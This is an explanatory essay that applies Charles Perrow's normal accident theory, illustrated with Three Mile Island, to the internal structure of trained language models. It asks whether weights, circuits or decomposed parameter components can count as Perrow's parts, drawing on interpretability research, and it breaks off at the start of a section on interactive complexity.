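# Normal accident theory applied to the internals of a single trained model

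## What does normal accident theory claim, and what is inside a trained network?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when competent people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in full in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow claims that if a system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than anyone can contain it, the system will sooner or later have an accident that no single failure explains. His cases were nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams, all of which have separate parts.

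A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from numbers set by training rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model, for instance, can translate a letter, write software and decline a dangerous request using largely the same numbers. One could see such a network as the extreme case of what worried Perrow, a machine in which everything affects everything else. Or the theory might not apply at all, because it concerns failures of separate parts and a network may not have separate parts. Choosing between these views requires knowing exactly what Perrow's terms mean and how a network works.

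### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two cooling circuits. Water in the primary circuit, under enough pressure to stay liquid, carried heat from the core to a steam generator. There it boiled the water of the secondary circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. On March 28, 1979 four things went wrong within thirteen seconds. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a detailed account of Perrow's book for a university course, gives them in order:

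1. The pumps of the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. The secondary circuit no longer drew heat from the primary one.
2. Emergency pumps started, as they should, but they pumped against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown it. Eight minutes passed before the operators found out.
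3. Pressure in the primary circuit rose and a relief valve opened to let some of it off. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for 140 minutes.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The reactor shut down its chain reaction automatically, but fission products go on giving off heat for days, so the core still needed cooling. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, points out that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, the misleading light, which the plant had added after an earlier failure of the same valve.

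Together the failures produced a situation that the operators could not understand. As water escaped, pressure in the core fell and some of the remaining water turned to steam. Meanwhile, readings rose in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the primary circuit. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, and the available readings suggested that water still covered it. By then, high-pressure pumps were injecting cold water. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling up, because a full one cannot absorb shocks in the pipes, so they throttled the injection. This deprived the core of cooling it needed. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

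President Carter's commission named inappropriate action by the operators as the major cause of the accident. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, answered that this was an error only in hindsight, because the operators had to decide about the injection before they could know what kind of leak they had. He reports that the manufacturer then sent out new instructions in favor of keeping the injection on. Another plant followed them some months later with dangerous results, and the instructions went back to something close to the old ones. Perrow called the way small failures multiplied "negative synergy", in which "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand".

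His own article also contains the best evidence for a critic. Relief valves of this kind had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a very similar accident while running at only about nine percent power, and its operators found the faulty valve in time. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dangerous sequence in a report that reached the nuclear regulator that November. Perrow replies that utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and that only an accident reveals which of them mattered. That is a fair defense of the people in the control room, but the engineer's report weakens the claim that the interaction was "unanticipated". Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questioned whether the theory fits even its model case.

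### What counts as an accident

Perrow divides a system into four levels. A *part* is a single item, such as a valve. A *unit* is a group of parts with one function, such as a steam generator. A *subsystem* combines several units. The secondary cooling subsystem, for example, includes the steam generator, pumps, piping and water purification equipment. The *system* is the whole plant.

Perrow uses the levels to separate incidents from accidents. He calls a disruption an incident if it stays within a part or a unit, even if the plant has to shut down, and an accident if it damages a subsystem or the whole system. The definition of an accident, which Haimes (2004) quotes in *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, also requires that the failure damage more than one unit and disrupt the system's present or future output. Safety devices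 are often at the boundary between units and subsystems, so how they behave often determines whether an event becomes an incident or an accident.

Accidents in turn come in two kinds:

- In a **component failure accident**, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". A pump fails, the machinery behind it overheats, and any engineer could have said beforehand that it would.
- A **system accident**, or normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures".

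Component failure accidents and system accidents both start with the failure of a part. They differ in whether the designers and properly trained operators could foresee, or at least understand, what followed. The type of plant does not determine the kind of accident. In the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident, even though he considers the plant complex and tightly coupled.

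There is some looseness in how many failures a system accident needs. The book's definition says several. In his 1981 article Perrow allowed a normal accident to have a single source, as long as the source led to further events that nobody had anticipated. (Whether an accident can happen with no failed part at all is a separate dispute.)

System accidents are a small minority of accidents. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year when Perrow wrote the book. He estimated that about 10 percent described accidents rather than incidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them minor.

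In this theory, "component" covers more than hardware, so a faulty manual is a failed component just as a cracked pipe is. Perrow lists six kinds of component: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. The first four contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. The indicator light was a design failure, the stuck valve was an equipment failure, the rule about the pressurizer was a procedure that did harm in this case, and somebody had forgotten to reopen the emergency valves. What would count as a component of a trained model is open to argument.

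### Complexity and coupling

Two properties determine how prone a system is to system accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, the degree to which a system's parts can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. *Linear* interactions, by contrast, follow the expected sequence or are at least easy to see. A system can be large or sophisticated without being complex in this sense. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives the example of a sheet of advanced composite material, which is a simple system despite being a sophisticated product.

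*Tight coupling* is the absence of slack between parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a tightly coupled system as one where a change in one part can rapidly affect the state of many others. Loosely coupled systems can absorb a failure or leave time for someone to deal with it.

Perrow lists eight features of complexity and six of tight coupling, and pairs each with its opposite. The table follows the version in *Accidents, Normal*, with some wording simplified.

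| Property | Mark | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Parts close together | Parts spread out in space |
| Complexity | Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Complexity | Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Complexity | Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Complexity | Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Complexity | Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls |
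| Complexity | Indirect information | Direct information |
| Complexity | Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |
| Tight coupling | No delays possible | Delays possible |
| Tight coupling | Fixed order of steps | Order can change |
| Tight coupling | One method only | Alternative methods |
| Tight coupling | Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack available |
| Tight coupling | Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
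| Tight coupling | Substitutions limited and planned in advance | Substitutions also turn up by luck |

A *common-mode connection* is one part that serves several functions, so that its disturbance affects all of them. Chemical plants often use the waste heat of one process to warm another. This saves fuel, but if the heat exchanger fails, both processes go wrong and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together. Proximity matters because one explosion can disable two otherwise unrelated subsystems that are close together. The Three Mile Island operators had indirect information about the water in the core. Limited understanding is typical of what Perrow calls transformation processes, such as chemical reactions, where engineers may know from experience that a process works without fully knowing why. He contrasts these with assembly, where one can usually see what is happening.

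The last two marks of tight coupling concern recovery. A tightly coupled system can survive a failure if its designers anticipated it and built in a remedy, whereas people can improvise a remedy in a loosely coupled system.

Crossing the two properties gives Perrow's chart, with one of his examples in each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
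| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | University |

When part of a dam gives way, everybody understands what is happening, but nobody can stop the failure from spreading. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, and even welcome, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In most manufacturing, the steps form a visible sequence, and a maker can store half-finished goods or switch suppliers. Only the nuclear plant combines unexpected interactions with failures that spread quickly. System accidents occur mainly in systems with this combination, because operators don't have the time they need to work out what is going on.

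Both properties are matters of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and Perrow estimates that the systems at risk are those where perhaps 90 percent are linear instead of 99 percent. The lists have no units or weights, so placing a system on the chart is largely a matter of judgment. Perrow later welcomed a study by Wolf and Berniker that developed measures of both properties for petrochemical plants, and he reports that it supported the theory. It is also doubtful how independent the axes are. Dulac and colleagues hold that tightly coupled designs lead to interactive complexity. That claim fits the nuclear plant well but the dam rather badly.

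A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* compared high-risk systems with the steps of a computer program, because a faulty command takes effect within microseconds, leaving no time to correct it. The review still classed programs as linear, because their steps run in a predetermined order. By 2001 Perrow was naming software failures among the candidates for his list of risky systems.

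### What "normal" means

In normal accident theory, a "normal" accident is one that arises from the nature of the system, even if it rarely happens. Perrow's comparison was that "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Downer explains how an accident can be nearly inevitable even though each combination of faults that could cause one is very rare. Any large installation constantly runs with small faults, such as blown fuses, stuck valves and lights that somebody has covered up. The chance that a particular set of them will coincide in a harmful way may be one in a billion, and no engineer can plan around it. But a system with millions of interacting parts has billions of such combinations. Suppose there are a billion independent combinations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given period. The chance that none occurs is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37 percent,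 so the chance that at least one occurs is about 63 percent. After five such periods, it is above 99 percent. Nobody could have predicted which combination would occur, and the same one will probably never recur. Downer infers that engineers learn little from a normal accident, since they learn nothing new about valves from one that sticks.

Complexity and coupling cannot cause an accident on their own. The short note *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects to Perrow's remark that the two properties "inevitably will produce an accident." It argues that they are lasting states, and that only an event, such as a small failure, can cause another event. The theory assumes that such failures will always occur.

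Perrow used the term "system accident" sparingly. He excluded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. In the purest case of a system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. He therefore concluded that if trying harder cannot remove the risk, society should abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, shrink them, or rebuild them with simpler interactions and more slack.

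Normal accident theory predicts accidents but gives no rate, which makes the prediction hard to test. When people asked why there had been so few reactor disasters, Perrow answered that the industry was young and had fewer than 35 reactor-years of experience with reactors the size of Three Mile Island's. That answer was reasonable in 1984, but the theory does not specify how many years without a disaster would count against it. Its claims about structure can be checked against any system whose workings are known, and the mechanics of a trained network, at least, are known.

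### Inside a trained network

A network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. In a language model, the software cuts the input text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. The network's output is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete.

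The computation proceeds in *layers*. In the simplest kind, a layer takes the list *a* that the previous layer produced and computes

*a′* = φ(*Wa* + *b*).

The table *W* and the list *b* contain the **weights**, the numbers that determine what the network does and stay the same from one input to the next. To compute each number in *a′*, the network takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in *a*, adds an offset, and applies a nonlinear function φ, which might, for instance, replace every negative number with zero. The values *a* and *a′* are the **activations**, which are temporary and depend on the input.

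φ lets the effect of changing one input number depend on the others. Without it, any stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, and that effect would never depend on the other inputs. Mathematicians call a function of this simpler kind linear, and the kind that φ makes possible nonlinear. Perrow uses "linear" differently, for a system whose interactions people expect or can see. A function that is nonlinear in the mathematical sense may still be fully understood.

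Most language models are *transformers*, which have two main types of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately, much as in the formula above. Every layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for that position, and all later layers take that list as input. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and 96 blocks, each with one layer of each type. Its running list has 12,288 numbers per position. Its activations can represent properties of the text, such as its language, which researchers call *features*. A feature usually corresponds to a pattern across many activations, not to a single number.

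No engineer chooses the weights. Before training they are random. The developer defines a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is; for a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Calculus then yields the *gradient*, which tells for each weight how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

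new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over and over, each time with a different batch of text. Nothing in it reserves some weights for French and others for arithmetic. A division of labor may emerge, but nobody has drawn it up in advance, and there is no blueprint to consult as there is for a reactor.

After this first stage, developers **fine-tune** the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of material, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse to help with weapons. They may use example answers, or reward the answers that people or other models rate more highly. Training again proceeds in small steps along a gradient. Some methods adjust all the weights, while others adjust only a few or a small set of additional ones. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay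 fixed until the developer updates it.

### Two kinds of coupling

Parts of a network can therefore affect each other in two ways. In *run-time coupling*, an early layer affects later ones through the activations it passes on while the network processes an input. The effects can last within one answer because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. They do not normally reach other conversations, because the weights have not changed and the next user's text starts a fresh set of activations.

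*Training-time coupling* links behaviors through the weights. For example, a very small network might have two weights, both 0.5, and no φ, so its output is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The developer wants input A to give 2 instead of 1 and is satisfied with the outputs for B and C. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for A is −1 for each weight. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights to 0.6.

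| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B: (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C: (1, −1) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A has moved toward its target. B has also changed, although no training example included it. This is *spillover*, a change in a behavior that the training did not target. C uses the same two weights as A but has not changed, because the effects of the two weight changes cancel out. Shared weights therefore make spillover possible but do not guarantee it. For a small step in a network of any size, the change in an output is approximately −η times the sum, over all weights, of the training gradient for each weight multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight. This sum may be large, small or zero.

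Running the little network on A, no matter how many times, would not have changed its answer to B. A disturbance in the activations passes through the layers in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to intervene, and its direct effects end with the conversation. A change in the weights happens when the developer decides to make it, with as much time for testing as the developer allows, and it affects every later use of the model. The corresponding difference in a power plant is between running the reactor and modifying it. But a new emergency procedure in a plant doesn't physically change the relief valve, while fine-tuning a network to teach it one new behavior may change the weights that all its old behaviors depend on.

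## Is a trained model one component or many?

Perrow's definitions depend on parts that an engineer can identify and replace, such as a relief valve, because an accident has to damage more than one unit, and a system accident needs several failures that interact. If a trained model is one component, anything that goes wrong inside it is a single component failure, and normal accident theory applies only to the equipment and people around it. If the model consists of many components, the theory might apply to the model alone.

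### Where writers on AI draw the line

Most people who have applied Perrow to AI place the model inside a larger system. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) describes that system as made up of sensors, algorithms and human operators. He considers many algorithms complex in themselves, but he attributes coupling mostly to the setting. AI that trades at high speed or runs in a large network is tightly coupled because its errors spread before a person can stop them. An algorithm that advises courts on sentencing is less tightly coupled because a human organization acts on its output slowly. The same model could therefore be tightly coupled in one setting and loosely coupled in another.

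Maas also uses the term "common-mode" more loosely than Perrow does, applying it to failures where it is unclear whether a sensor, the training data or a hostile input caused the error. Perrow's common-mode connections are shared parts, and engineers may know exactly which part is shared.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) likewise treats the AI and the organization that uses it as one system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) examines how an AI component changes the risks of the system around it. One of its examples is Pandora, an image captioning system with an object detector, a language model and a program that ranks the captions. Pandora predicts failures partly from small errors that build up across the three. Perrow's vocabulary suits Pandora well because the system's parts have names, separate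 jobs and visible connections.

More recent work draws the system boundary just as widely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes an AI coding agent working in a leading laboratory and describes a system that "extends well beyond the model itself". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which cites Perrow, counts people among the components, often as the most hazardous ones.

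Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, place AI on Perrow's chart. They rate deep networks as complex because nobody can tell in advance what one will do with an input it has not seen. They also cite a 2021 workshop paper by Chan on normal accidents and AI, mainly for the point that models can behave badly on data unlike their training data. But they hold that AI models are "not tightly coupled", since few systems join models together. They treat the whole model as one component and count only its connections to other systems as coupling. They expect coupling to grow. A language model that controlled a car's brakes and steering would be tightly coupled to them, and a screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a newsletter item on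 their essay, noted that OpenAI had since begun to support plugins, which connect a model to other software. On this view, a plugin tightens the coupling even though the model's weights stay the same.

Machine translation, which Bianchi and colleagues use as an example, shows the problem with treating a whole model as one component. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as tagging parts of speech, choosing words and forming endings, and developers could check the result of each step before the next one used it. Now one network does everything, without those checks. The later stages of the work still depend on the earlier ones, but people can no longer step in between them. A chart with models as its components shows no coupling between these stages, because the dependence is now inside a single component.

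At the other extreme, one can treat the weights and layers as the interacting components, which would make a network a complex adaptive system like an ecosystem or a financial market. The comparison partly fits, because networks often learn several copies of the same function, and abilities form without anyone deciding where, so there is no obvious place to intervene. But weights do not adapt by themselves as animals and firms do; the training procedure changes them. The comparison would be stronger if groups of weights formed units with some organization of their own. Researchers can investigate whether they do once they have settled what would count as a unit.

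### What makes something a part

In a report on classifying the causes of aircraft accidents, Ladkin argues that systems don't come already divided into parts. Analysts pick out a subsystem by following a chain of causes, by asking which supplier it came from, or by habit. The Airbus A320, for example, has seven flight control computers. Normally four of them, with two hydraulic systems, can move the elevators, but the "elevator control system" has no fixed list of parts because it loses some of these members whenever one of them fails.

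Suppose two of those computers are each waiting for a message from the other. They will wait forever, although neither has broken. An engineer who lists the computers separately will call this an interaction failure, whereas one who treats the pair as a single component will call it a component failure. Perrow's distinction between component failure accidents and system accidents depends partly on what people foresaw and partly on how many things failed, and that number changes with the list of parts.

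Ladkin does not conclude that all divisions are equally good. He notes that a person can choose any pair of whole numbers that adds up to 30, but the choice does not affect the arithmetic. Similarly, a system's structure limits which divisions are useful.

The economist Herbert Simon described one such limit in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, and differences between rooms halve every twenty hours. After five hours, an 8-degree difference between two cubicles has shrunk to 0.25 degrees, while an 8-degree difference between two rooms is still 6.7 degrees. Anyone interested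 in the next few hours can study each room by itself. Over several days the rooms affect each other, but only their average temperatures matter. An analyst could also group one cubicle from each room and call the group a part, but this would be no use because each cubicle exchanges heat mainly with others in its own room.

Whether a system is nearly decomposable depends on which interactions one measures. Two groups of weights might be strongly coupled during training but almost uncoupled at run time.

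A part should meet three conditions to be usable in Perrow's theory. An analyst can identify it without knowing how an accident turned out, it has its own function, and a developer can change or replace it without changing the rest of the system. The relief valve at Three Mile Island met all three. It was on the plant's drawings, it released pressure, and workers could have replaced it without rebuilding the reactor.

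### Seven candidates inside a network

| Candidate | Can an analyst pick it out beforehand? | Does it have its own function? | Can a developer change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Yes | No | Yes, but many behaviors may change |
| Neuron | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, with similar side effects |
| Attention head | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, with similar side effects |
| Layer | Yes | Only a broad one | Rarely without retraining |
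| Feature | Partly; the result depends on the method | It carries information | For one input, through the activations |
| Circuit | Usually only after choosing a behavior | Yes | Sometimes |
| Behavior | Yes, if a tester thinks of it | It is itself a function | Not reliably |

A single weight is easy to find and change, but it has no function that anyone could name. In the two-weight network from the previous section, raising only *w*₁ by 0.1 raises the outputs for A, B and C by 0.1 each. In a large model, each weight contributes one term to a sum of thousands.

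A *neuron* is one number in a layer's activations, together with the weights that compute it. Attention layers consist of several *heads*, each of which selects information from other positions in the text. Neurons, heads and layers all appear in the network's design, so an analyst can list them before training begins. But Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a neuron, head or layer does not always correspond to one interpretable computation. In the small language model they studied, one head attends mostly to the preceding token, but other heads in the same layer also do some of this, and the weights responsible are spread across all of these heads.

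In one test, removing nearly all the output of the last attention layer lowered the model's predicted probability of a closing bracket, ">", only from 0.547 to 0.498. Doing the same to the attention layer before it, in a harsher version of the test, lowered the probability to below 0.001. Such a test shows where a computation takes place, but a layer has room for many computations, most of them unrelated to brackets.

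Features are closer to what a person would recognize as meaningful. But a feature is information passing through the network, like the pressure in a pipe, and in normal accident theory the component would be the pipe. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, note that finding a feature does not reveal which weights produce or use it. Superposition also makes features harder to tell apart. Their number is uncertain too, because the usual methods express activations through a "dictionary" of features whose size the researcher sets, and a larger dictionary tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for two such methods, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion.

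A *circuit* is a set of mechanisms that together produce one behavior. In the best-known example, a language model reads a sentence in which John gives something away, and must predict that Mary, who was mentioned earlier, receives it. Some attention heads detect that John's name has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit like this performs a real function and is about the right size to resemble Perrow's units. But researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a behavior and then searching for what produces it, so they don't look for the circuits behind failures that nobody has imagined.

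A tester can name a behavior in advance, such as declining to help with weapons. A trained refusal is rather like one of Perrow's procedures, except that fine-tuning it may change other behaviors too. Behaviors are also hard to count. Refusing requests about weapons could be one behavior or a thousand, depending on how finely the tester divides the requests.

### Searching the weights for parts

If the designed parts have no clear function, and the parts with a function have no clear location, researchers can look for parts in the weights themselves. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) does this in a way close to Simon's idea. It treats neurons as points and weights as links, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Trained networks usually had more of this structure than untrained ones, but the strength of the links does not show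 what a group does.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for modules by function. They froze a trained network and trained a mask, a list of on-off switches for its weights, to find a subset that could still do one subtask. Different subtasks often used different weights, but the networks frequently failed to reuse weights when the same operation was needed elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues object to learned masks in general because the search tests a subset only with every other weight fully switched off. If the other weights did nothing, the subset should also work with them switched half off, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that most subsets would.

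*Parameter decomposition* divides the weights in another way. It splits the values of the weights, so that one weight can belong partly to several components. In its simplest form each component consists of two lists of numbers, *v* and *u*. The component computes a weighted sum of its input using *v*, and then adds that multiple of *u* to the output. Researchers say that it "reads" along *v* and "writes" along *u*. A whole table of weights is then a sum of such components:

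*Wx* = (*v*₁·*x*)*u*₁ + (*v*₂·*x*)*u*₂ + …

But the same table can be written as many such sums. Take a table that copies two numbers, (*a*, *b*), to the output. One can split it into a component that copies *a* and a component that copies *b*, or into a component that writes the average, (*a* + *b*)/2, in both places and a component that writes (*a* − *b*)/2 in the first place and its negative in the second. Both pairs add up to the same weights. Cao and colleagues observe that the weights alone do not determine which components the model uses.

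Each method therefore needs further conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the first method, by Braun and colleagues, which estimated how important each component was for a given input, ran the network with only the most important ones, and adjusted the components until the output matched the original network's. The components also had to be simple and add up to the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced the ranking with random removal of components and worked on somewhat harder problems, though mainly in toy models.

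Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose a complete language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million weights. Their procedure works like this:

1. Write each table of weights as a sum of simple components plus a remainder, which training keeps small.
2. Train a second network to estimate, for each component and each token, how much the output depends on that component, from 0 to 1.
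3. Remove components with low estimates, wholly or partly, and measure how far the output departs from the original. Choose some combinations at random, and search for others that do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the components and the estimates so that the removals do little damage, while as few components as possible count as important.

Removing components in every combination is a strict requirement. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test that only removed them together would miss their importance. This test also removes each one alone, which changes the output and shows that both matter. Of the methods described here, it comes closest to checking for the hidden interactions that worried Perrow.

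The decomposition allowed for up to 38,912 components, of which the model used 9,972. On average, 205 were important for any one token, about 2 percent of those in use. The researchers repeated the procedure with half, twice and four times as many available components. Counted slightly differently, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. This is good evidence that the components are not just a product of the settings, especially since the number of dictionary features rose with the size of the dictionary.

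Many components also have a recognizable function. One activates on the word "it" and another on forms of "to be", and together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. When the researchers removed this pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had relied on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues managed to change one component of a model alone, but the edit also disturbed other text. The component responds to the first character of a text emoticon, such as a colon, and they changed its output so that the model completed every emoticon as a surprised face. Fine-tuning a small set of additional weights on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, fine-tuning disturbed both kinds of text less than the edit did. The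 researchers say they chose an unusually easy case.

### How firm are the parts?

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, obtained cleaner edits by looking for only a few components at a time. Their method separates out the components that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. They tested it on a twelve-block model, using two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components. Removing those specific to one line erased its completion and left the model's output on other text almost unchanged. The researchers then swapped what two pairs of components write, and the model began to complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The procedure had not trained the components to survive such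 a swap, and these were the only two pairs they tried. This is the best evidence so far that some components inside a language model are replaceable in roughly the way that a valve is, though the researchers note that short memorized phrases are an easy target.

It is less clear that another analyst would find the same parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared two runs of the full decomposition that started from different random numbers, matching each component in one run with the most similar one in the other. On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, the average was 0.48 for what the components write and 0.51 for what they read. So the number of components is stable, but their exact content depends partly on chance. Vigouroux and Sharkey's own method gave much closer agreement for the two lines of Python, particularly in what the components read.

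The method of Bushnaq and colleagues may also fail to find coherent components in larger models. Cao and colleagues tried it on a single table of weights from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. To measure whether the components had a coherent function, they gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing. With components from Cao and colleagues' own method, it succeeded 62 percent of the time. Their method ties each component to a feature in the activations and checks it against the output of the table it came from, rather than the model's final answer. They also applied it to one table in Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights.

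The comparison calls for some caution because the inventors of a competing method made it, and it covers only one table, which is far from a whole model. Cao and colleagues also got their better score without requiring that unused components be removable in any combination. They tried that requirement but dropped it after finding mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to understand but have passed a weaker test of independence, the property an accident theorist would most want to know about.

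Even the stricter test has limits. An adversarial search for harmful combinations of removals moved the small model's output a moderate distance from the original after 20 steps (0.83, where 0 means no change), then 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components wrecks the output. This resembles Downer's rare combinations of small faults, except that in ordinary use all the weights stay in place. The result therefore counts against the division into parts but does not show that the model is prone to accidents.

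The decomposition also leaves a good deal of the model's ability unexplained. With all its components, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 82 percent of its training, but with only the components that count as important for each token, it matches the original after just 8 to 12 percent. These percentages exaggerate the gap, because later training brings only small improvements. The loss rises from 2.71 to about 3. Still, the difference comes from components that the method classifies as unimportant.

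A more serious problem for Perrow's purposes is that researchers know the components better than the interactions between them. Bushnaq and colleagues can draw a graph of how strongly each component influences others for a given input, but they stress that the graph does not contain the rule by which the influences combine, and that one cannot compute the model's output from it. An example from Ladkin shows why a list of parts must also include the connections between them. Two boxes each send out a zero if they receive one and otherwise do nothing, and each box's output is connected to the other's input. Either zeros circulate forever or nothing happens, and the description of the boxes does not determine which.

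Whether a graph holds up also depends on how strictly it is tested. A graph of 14 components correctly predicts a closing bracket when all other components are fully removed, but fails completely if an adversary may choose which of them to leave in. A graph that withstands the adversary on a similar prediction has 162 components. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter doubted that transformers, except perhaps small ones, are sparse enough for short explanations. Another comment identified circuits that are active nearly all the time as the hard case. The two components that direct attention to recent tokens fit this description, as they are important for 97 percent and nearly 100 percent of tokens.

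### Which parts Perrow could use

An analysis of accidents in a factory or hospital that uses AI can reasonably treat the whole model as one component, as Maas and Bianchi et al. do. Inside the model, the best candidates for Perrow's parts are the components that decomposition finds in the weights. The best candidates for his units are circuits that researchers assemble from those components before anything has gone wrong. Layers and heads are useful as locations, and features are useful as instrument readings.

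The fit is still imperfect, because circuits share components much more than units in a plant share valves. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a small model for both lines of Python together, they found 77 components, 32 of which seemed to serve both lines. In another experiment, they searched for all the components the model uses to process CSS, a language for styling web pages, and found 1,638. They could not remove the skill simply by deleting them all, because many were also active on other text. Perrow calls a disruption an incident if it stays within one unit. If two circuits share a component, a fault in that component affects two units at once, so by his definition many small disturbances in a network would come close to being accidents. A developer would have to decide how much damage to a circuit counts before the distinction between incidents and accidents was useful.

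It also matters when the analyst finds the parts. In February 1998 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Taipei after failing to keep to the right altitude on approach. Ladkin suggests that investigators could define an "altitude control system" to study the accident, even if nobody had identified one when the aircraft was built. It would run from the pressure sensors through the displays, the pilot's eyes, brain and muscles, and the control stick to the elevators. This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, because all those elements existed before the crash and engineers can test each of them.

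Drawing component boundaries after a model has failed would not test normal accident theory, because the investigator could choose the result. They could put one boundary around everything that contributed and report a single failed component, or put boundaries between the contributions and report an unforeseen interaction. Calling the interaction unanticipated would also mean little, because developers cannot anticipate how parts will interact if they have no list of parts. Perrow could estimate that system accidents were a small share of all accidents because plants filed thousands of reports about valves and pumps that already had names. Maas notes that for some AI systems it is unclear what a near-accident would look like.

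Developers could avoid this by decomposing a model before release, recording its components and their known connections, and using the same division when they investigate a failure. Targeted decomposition takes less work, but it partly reintroduces the problem because the components it finds depend on the inputs the researcher chose. If those inputs come from the failure being investigated, the components depend on that failure too.

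## Are interactions inside a network complex in Perrow's sense?

By complexity, Perrow means how components affect each other, which a list of components does not show, even if a developer draws it up before release. In *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a page of extracts from his book, he warns that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not whole systems. He describes complex interactions as ones that nobody designed into the system, or that somebody designed but people rarely see and so forget.

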